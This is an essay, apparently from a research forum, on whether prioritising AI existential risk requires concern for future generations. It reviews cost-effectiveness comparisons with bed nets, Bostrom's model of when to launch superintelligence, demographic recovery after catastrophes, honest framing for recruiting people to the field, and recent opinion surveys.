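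In 2023, Rethink Priorities tested an assumption between Lifland's and longtermism's, valuing everyone living in the next 120 to 180 years equally and ignoring everyone after that. It simulated a $100 million project under twelve scenarios, which varied how likely the project was to have any effect, how likely it was to backfire and how much risk it removed. In several scenarios, the project had a 45% chance of making things worse if it had any effect.

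In the study, a project that removes 0.015 percentage points of risk per $1 billion, or one point per $67 billion or so, is ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed net charity. On Lifland's assumption, the same project saves a life for roughly $830, which is about five times as cost-effective as bed nets. Adding a few generations therefore only about doubles the project's advantage, and some of that increase may come from the smaller disasters that the study also includes. In the three most cautious scenarios, reducing risk was within a factor of ten of bed nets in either direction. With Rethink Priorities' own moral weights for animals, campaigns to free hens from cages were more cost-effective than reducing risk in every scenario except the three described as implausible in the study.

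### When AI might also save lives

All these estimates count the people AI might kill but not the people it might save. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to include both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), while considering only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that did what we wanted might cure ageing and most diseases.

Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. Anyone who kept that death rate for good would live another 1,400 years on average, while people alive today have about 40 years left. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

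(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 0.029

x < 0.97

So for someone who cares only about the expected years of people now alive, launching superintelligence is better than never launching it at any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

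But there is also the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the fraction in the brackets is one or less, launching immediately is best under the model. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's delay lowers it by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of living people die in that year, so it is best to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of delay lowers it by five points, and the best delay is about nine years.

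Very long waits are best only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so his fuller models often favour finishing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a badly handled pause could do harm and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

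This upside does little to settle the choice between AI safety and bed nets. Each percentage point of risk removed is now worth 14 expected years to everyone alive, but a child saved from malaria may also live those 1,400 years. The upside matters much more for proposals to slow AI down. Decades of delay for a small gain in safety could be acceptable to someone who values future generations, but often not to someone who counts only present people. I think this supports Lifland's thesis more strongly than anything in his table, because here the two outlooks lead to opposite recommendations.

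In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. He accepted that the prospects for longer life were excellent if the AI was safe, but objected that the paper left out future generations and counted people's wellbeing while mostly ignoring their preferences. He suspected that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He also wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took the gamble, and found no mention of consent in the paper.

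Readers on the forum LessWrong made similar complaints, and one noticed an awkward consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By the simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years, more than 40. Others asked why he had given so little space to anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence.

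Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and it made sense to work out the parts separately. He added that voters and governments put little weight on people who might exist in the distant future, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but Häggström's point about preferences still holds, because many living people want humanity to continue after them, and a theory that counts only living people could still include their preferences.

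### The 2022 inputs today

The cost of saving a life through bed nets and similar programmes has barely changed. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost, for grants made from 2022 to 2024, at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for bed nets. Using these costs with Lifland's figures for AI work makes it between 9 and 15 times as cost-effective as global health work, instead of 12 times.

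Spending on AI safety has grown, which weakens Lifland's estimate. In 2021, Todd put spending on the top priorities across all existential risks at less than $300 million a year. Researchers who modelled AI safety around that time assumed that the field would receive about $3 billion in total. One of them now expects the total to be much higher, especially if it includes the pay of safety staff at AI companies. If returns are logarithmic, ten times the cumulative spending makes saving the next life ten times as expensive.

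But newer estimates don't show such a rise. The website described in *Introducing Impact List* ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected impact of their donations. According to the same researcher, the site estimates that reducing existential risk from AI by one in a million costs $1.2 million. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that is $150 per life saved, less than half of Lifland's figure.

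A higher risk estimate moves the comparison the other way. Lifland used Ord's 10% in his post, but his own estimate of the risk of AI takeover was 35%, which lowers the cost of saving a life to $107. That figure is probably too low, because a takeover might not kill everyone, and people who think the risk is that high often think the problem is harder too, in which case $3 billion might remove less than 1% of the risk. But if $3 billion does remove 1%, the next dollar would have to achieve 42 times less than Lifland assumed for AI work to only match bed nets at $4,500 per life. That is within the factor of 10 to 100 that Todd guessed for diminishing returns.

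## How much concern for future people is needed, and should advocates say so?

Benjamin Todd, who thought Lifland had overlooked diminishing returns, guessed that existential risk was probably the top priority only for someone who values all future generations together at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. He called this a moderate weight on longtermism, well short of strong longtermism.

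The earlier figures lead to about the same range. If extinction also destroys a future worth *k* times the present generation, preventing it is worth 1 + *k* times as much as saving the living. With Todd's penalty for diminishing returns, AI work costs $3,750 to $37,500 per present life saved, against $4,500 for bed nets. At the low estimate, AI work is slightly more cost-effective than bed nets even without counting future people, and at the high estimate it matches them once the future is worth about seven times the present. But a top priority should do better than match bed nets, and for AI work to be ten times as cost-effective, *k* has to be about 7 at the low estimate and 82 at the high one.

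Whether that is a moderate demand depends on how many future people there will be. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number at around 10²⁴. With that many, each future person could count for less than a trillionth of a living one, and the future would still be worth 100 times the present. But suppose the population stays at eight billion, one in 40 living people dies each year, and we discount later years of life at a constant rate *r*. Everyone born from now on is then worth (1/40)/*r* times the present generation:

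| Yearly discount rate | Weight of a year of life a century from now | Value of everyone born later, relative to people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 1% | 0.5 times |
| 1% | 37% | 2.5 times |
| 0.25% | 78% | 10 times |
| 0.025% | 98% | 100 times |

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that most people who reject longtermism do care about the future, at some discount, and that existential risk work tends to look good at small discount rates. On these assumptions, the rate has to be a fraction of one percent.

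Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours put his own threshold near the bottom of Todd's range. He had tweeted that he would probably work on global poverty or animal welfare if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years. Lifland took this as pessimism about tractability, since 1,000 years adds more than ten generations. Lempel replied that he had put little effort into the tweet and was more comfortable saying that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if the future were worth only about ten times the present. He didn't consider himself especially pessimistic about tractability. He thought the alternatives were better than Lifland's table implied, because he gave more weight to the suffering of chickens and believed the best global health projects beat GiveWell's charities. He also found poverty and animals more motivating and had more relevant experience there, so he was describing what he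 would do, which may differ from what he ought to do.

### Equal concern may not be enough

So far we have counted future people only for existential risk work, but a child saved from malaria may also grow up and have children. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, asked what happens if we count those descendants and give every generation equal weight.

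The usual argument assumes that humanity recovers from anything short of extinction. If half of all people die and the population later returns to its old level, the long-run loss is small, whereas extinction is permanent. Alexandrie and Eden, who are both economists, point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, and they compare three models of that choice:

- In the Malthusian model, survivors have more land and resources each, grow richer and have more children until the population recovers.
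- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. Losing half the population then leaves it half as large indefinitely.
- In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic model of modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. Survivors can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. With ordinary parameter values, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people causes an even larger percentage drop in the long run.

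Only the first model makes extinction a special case, and it describes modern societies badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen.

To compare the value of preventing different disasters, Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of people lost in the long run by the percentage lost immediately. Extinction and disasters with no recovery both score 1, while a disaster followed by full recovery scores close to 0. In their Barro-Becker calibration, disasters that kill about 35% of people score highest, at above 1.

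They also estimate how many future lives a donation could add without reducing existential risk. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000. Adding one person's share of the world's capital, so that the extra person doesn't make everyone else slightly poorer, costs another $40,000. If each person saved makes the population one eight-billionth larger forever, and 10²⁴ people are still to come, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion future lives, roughly 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending $100 on biosecurity.

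Alexandrie and Eden say nobody should take this number literally. Eight billion people at a time for a billion years comes to only about 10¹⁷ lives, so an expected 10²⁴ depends on something like settling space. In a future that large, resources may well limit the population again, which is the Malthusian case where the bed nets' effect fades. The scoring method also assumes that governments have already spent enough on each danger that another dollar would do living people equal good wherever it went. Shulman and Thornley's case for more government spending on catastrophes rests on the claim that governments haven't spent that much. If they are right, preventing extinction could still be the better use of money.

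Neither objection refutes Alexandrie and Eden's point about recovery. Someone who fully values future people can still have no strong reason to prioritize preventing extinction over preventing a war that kills a third of humanity, unless they expect the population to recover after the war. Lifland argued that prioritizing existential risk may require concern for future people, and Alexandrie and Eden give a reason to doubt that such concern is enough.

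### Which work changes

Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the 99% catastrophe is nearly as bad as extinction, because it kills 7.92 billion people and extinction would kill 80 million more. But for someone who also counts later generations and expects the survivors to recover, most of the harm of extinction comes from losing the last 1%, because those generations would never exist.

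Vitalik Buterin used a similar comparison to explain why longtermists worry more about AI than about pandemics. Sam Altman had asked whether "unaligned AGI could kill all of us" wasn't a powerful enough argument by itself. Buterin said it depended on what else one might work on. He thought the worst engineered pandemic was likely to kill about 99.99% of humanity and leave enough people to rebuild, while AI would kill everyone. A 99.99% death toll would leave about 800,000 survivors, so if only present people count, the two disasters are practically the same size, and the choice between them should depend on which is more likely and easier to prevent.

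The case for preparing for recovery also depends on values. One commenter on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* noted that pandemic refuges look much less worthwhile to someone who thinks a rise in deaths from 80% to 81% of the population is as bad as a rise from 99% to 100%. Work on emergency food supplies is easier to justify without concern for future people, because it could keep billions of living people from starving after a nuclear war. Another commenter pointed out that longtermists need to reduce existential risk permanently, since a long future requires surviving every century. Someone concerned with their own lifetime only needs to make the next few decades safer.

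The 2025 post's author initially wrote that longtermism was "not a crux" for work on either existential or lesser catastrophes, but agreed in the comments that it clearly matters for how a funder such as Open Philanthropy divides money between the two. This is a large concession, because the purpose of Lifland's comparison was to help divide money between causes.

### Do listeners need the real reasons?

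Alexander doubted that any of this mattered to ordinary listeners. He wrote that people asked to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't base their answer on a calculation. Effective altruists didn't follow such calculations either, since they spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined.

Lifland replied that his post was mainly about how advocates should present existential risk to people whose help they want. He felt it was "intellectually dishonest to some extent" to tell people that concern for the present alone leads to existential risk work if it is unclear whether it does. He cared most about honesty towards people who might do the work full time, because they need coherent reasons for it and should be the kind of people who care about philosophical arguments. He was less sure about donors, and even less sure about policymakers.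 He added that Alexander's appeal would be less dishonest if it included Alexander's own feeling that extinction is extra bad, which the original post had left out.

His advice on introducing the subject had three steps:

1. Explain existential or catastrophic risks before using the word "longtermism".
2. Say that many of the risks are near, but that part of the reason for giving them such priority is the long future humanity could have if it avoids them.
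3. Compare this with things people already care about for the sake of future humans, such as climate change.

Todd recommended much the same order, starting with the near-term danger and bringing in future generations a few steps later. His position is close to Alexander's, and the remaining difference is whether advocates can leave future generations out.

The journalist Matt Yglesias found the word "longtermism" puzzling, since the risks its supporters discuss are near and likely, and reducing them seemed important to him even without any "big philosophy ideas". Lifland agreed about society as a whole, but not about advice on individual careers. Yglesias found the movement's focus on careers eccentric, because "most people are old", but accepted that his argument didn't apply to career advice. The two questions differ because a voter who wants the government to spend more on AI safety gives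 up almost nothing else, while a 22-year-old choosing a career gives up the good they could have done in another one.

How dishonest the appeal is also depends on what listeners already believe. Todd remarked that the typical person isn't a neartermist, and common-sense morality includes concern for future generations. Someone who hears "AI might kill everyone" probably thinks of the end of humanity as well as eight billion deaths, and so already supplies the missing premise that future people matter. The appeal misleads only people who care solely about those alive today, and they are probably rare. But giving them the full reason takes one sentence, so there seems to be little reason for an advocate to omit it when asking someone to commit a career.

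### Will people recruited by fear stay?

MacAskill raised a practical objection in a comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He wrote that even if the two outlooks recommend the same work now, their agreement is fragile and could end as more money arrives or the evidence changes. He therefore wanted advocates to promote their goals, so that people could change their methods as circumstances change. As an example, he said that people advised to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which harms far more animals.

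He described three ways that an appeal to near-term danger could fail. People recruited this way might ignore other threats to the long-run future, such as people using well-behaved AI to make bad values permanent. They might notice that safe AI could give them "a digital immortality of bliss", decide the risk was worth taking and push for faster progress. Or AI might advance slowly, in which case they would lose interest and the people who had warned them would look foolish.

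The second possibility is serious. Bostrom's 2026 paper showed how far an argument for launching superintelligence can go if it counts only living people. The third looks much less likely than it did in 2022, given how fast AI has advanced.

A commenter replying to MacAskill argued that people have to accept the arguments about AI in any case, so teaching them longtermism first only adds a step. The commenter also thought that very few people accept those arguments and then decide to work on something else because they don't care about future people.

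*EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) made the fullest case for leading with the danger. Claire Zabel ran Open Philanthropy's programme for growing the longtermist community, so she was arguing against how her own field recruited. She asked readers to imagine that the field's members woke up with no memory of how they had got there and learned that existential risks might be imminent. She doubted they would decide that the best way to recruit others was to teach them effective altruism and then the moral importance of the far future. She thought they would instead say that a small group of people was doing reckless things with technology and that everyone might die.

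Zabel also raised a concern about honesty, opposite to Lifland's. She found it "a bit dicey" to welcome people to a broad movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. Both concerns are reasonable, and an advocate can address both by naming the problem first and then giving all the reasons for working on it.

She proposed only a medium-sized shift for a few years, and acknowledged some evidence against it. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism, and she knew of relatively few who had come through concern about the risk alone. But recruiters had mostly introduced people to the risk through effective altruism, so this is weak evidence of what the alternative could achieve. A reader, Jelle Donders, replied that effective altruists will work on existential risk for as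 long as it seems most important, whereas people recruited for that one cause may not notice when something else becomes more important.

Organizations were already moving in Zabel's direction. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noted that Open Philanthropy had changed the name of its longtermist growth team to refer to global catastrophic risks. Barnes was mildly opposed. He expected the change to attract more money, but also to lead to the neglect of longtermist projects that don't concern catastrophes.

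The 2025 post goes further and recommends that everyone talk less about longtermism, even among themselves. Its author accepts that improving the far future, beyond surviving to reach it, probably requires longtermism, but would still rather people asked whether a particular action has lasting, predictable effects. A commenter replied that it is hard to explain Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety and biosecurity without the influence of longtermist writing. The author agreed that such writing had motivated many people, but saw a 10–40% chance that it had driven away others who would have done useful work.

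### What the surveys measured

Rethink Priorities tested some of these claims in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (November 2024). In the first of three pilot studies, about 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each described in either moderate or more controversial terms. The controversial description of AI mentioned human extinction. The controversial versions were generally less popular, although the wording made little difference for pandemics.

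In the second study, about 2,100 Americans saw names alone, descriptions alone, or both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. In the third, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

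This supports Lifland's advice to delay the word "longtermism", but it is weaker evidence against mentioning future people. An average of 4.75 is still more favourable than neutral. The American study also described longtermism as influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" without naming a danger, while its description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics and nuclear war. People may like the idea but dislike the label, since MacAskill had cited earlier tests by the same group in which one of the three most popular messages was about securing a good future for "the children of their children". Testing is better than guessing here, as prediction markets on six of the new results got four wrong.

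Many more people now worry about the danger itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Concern doesn't make the issue a priority, though. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore left AI out of their top two, whereas Nanda had expected a 1% chance of extinction to be reason enough to consider a career in the field.

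None of these surveys asked whether people cared about future generations, so they can't show whether that concern separates the 6% from the rest. People's opinions of a phrase also don't show who would spend ten years on AI safety, or who would switch sides after learning that AI might cure ageing. To test MacAskill's prediction, someone would have to spend several years following people recruited with each argument and see what they did when the evidence changed.
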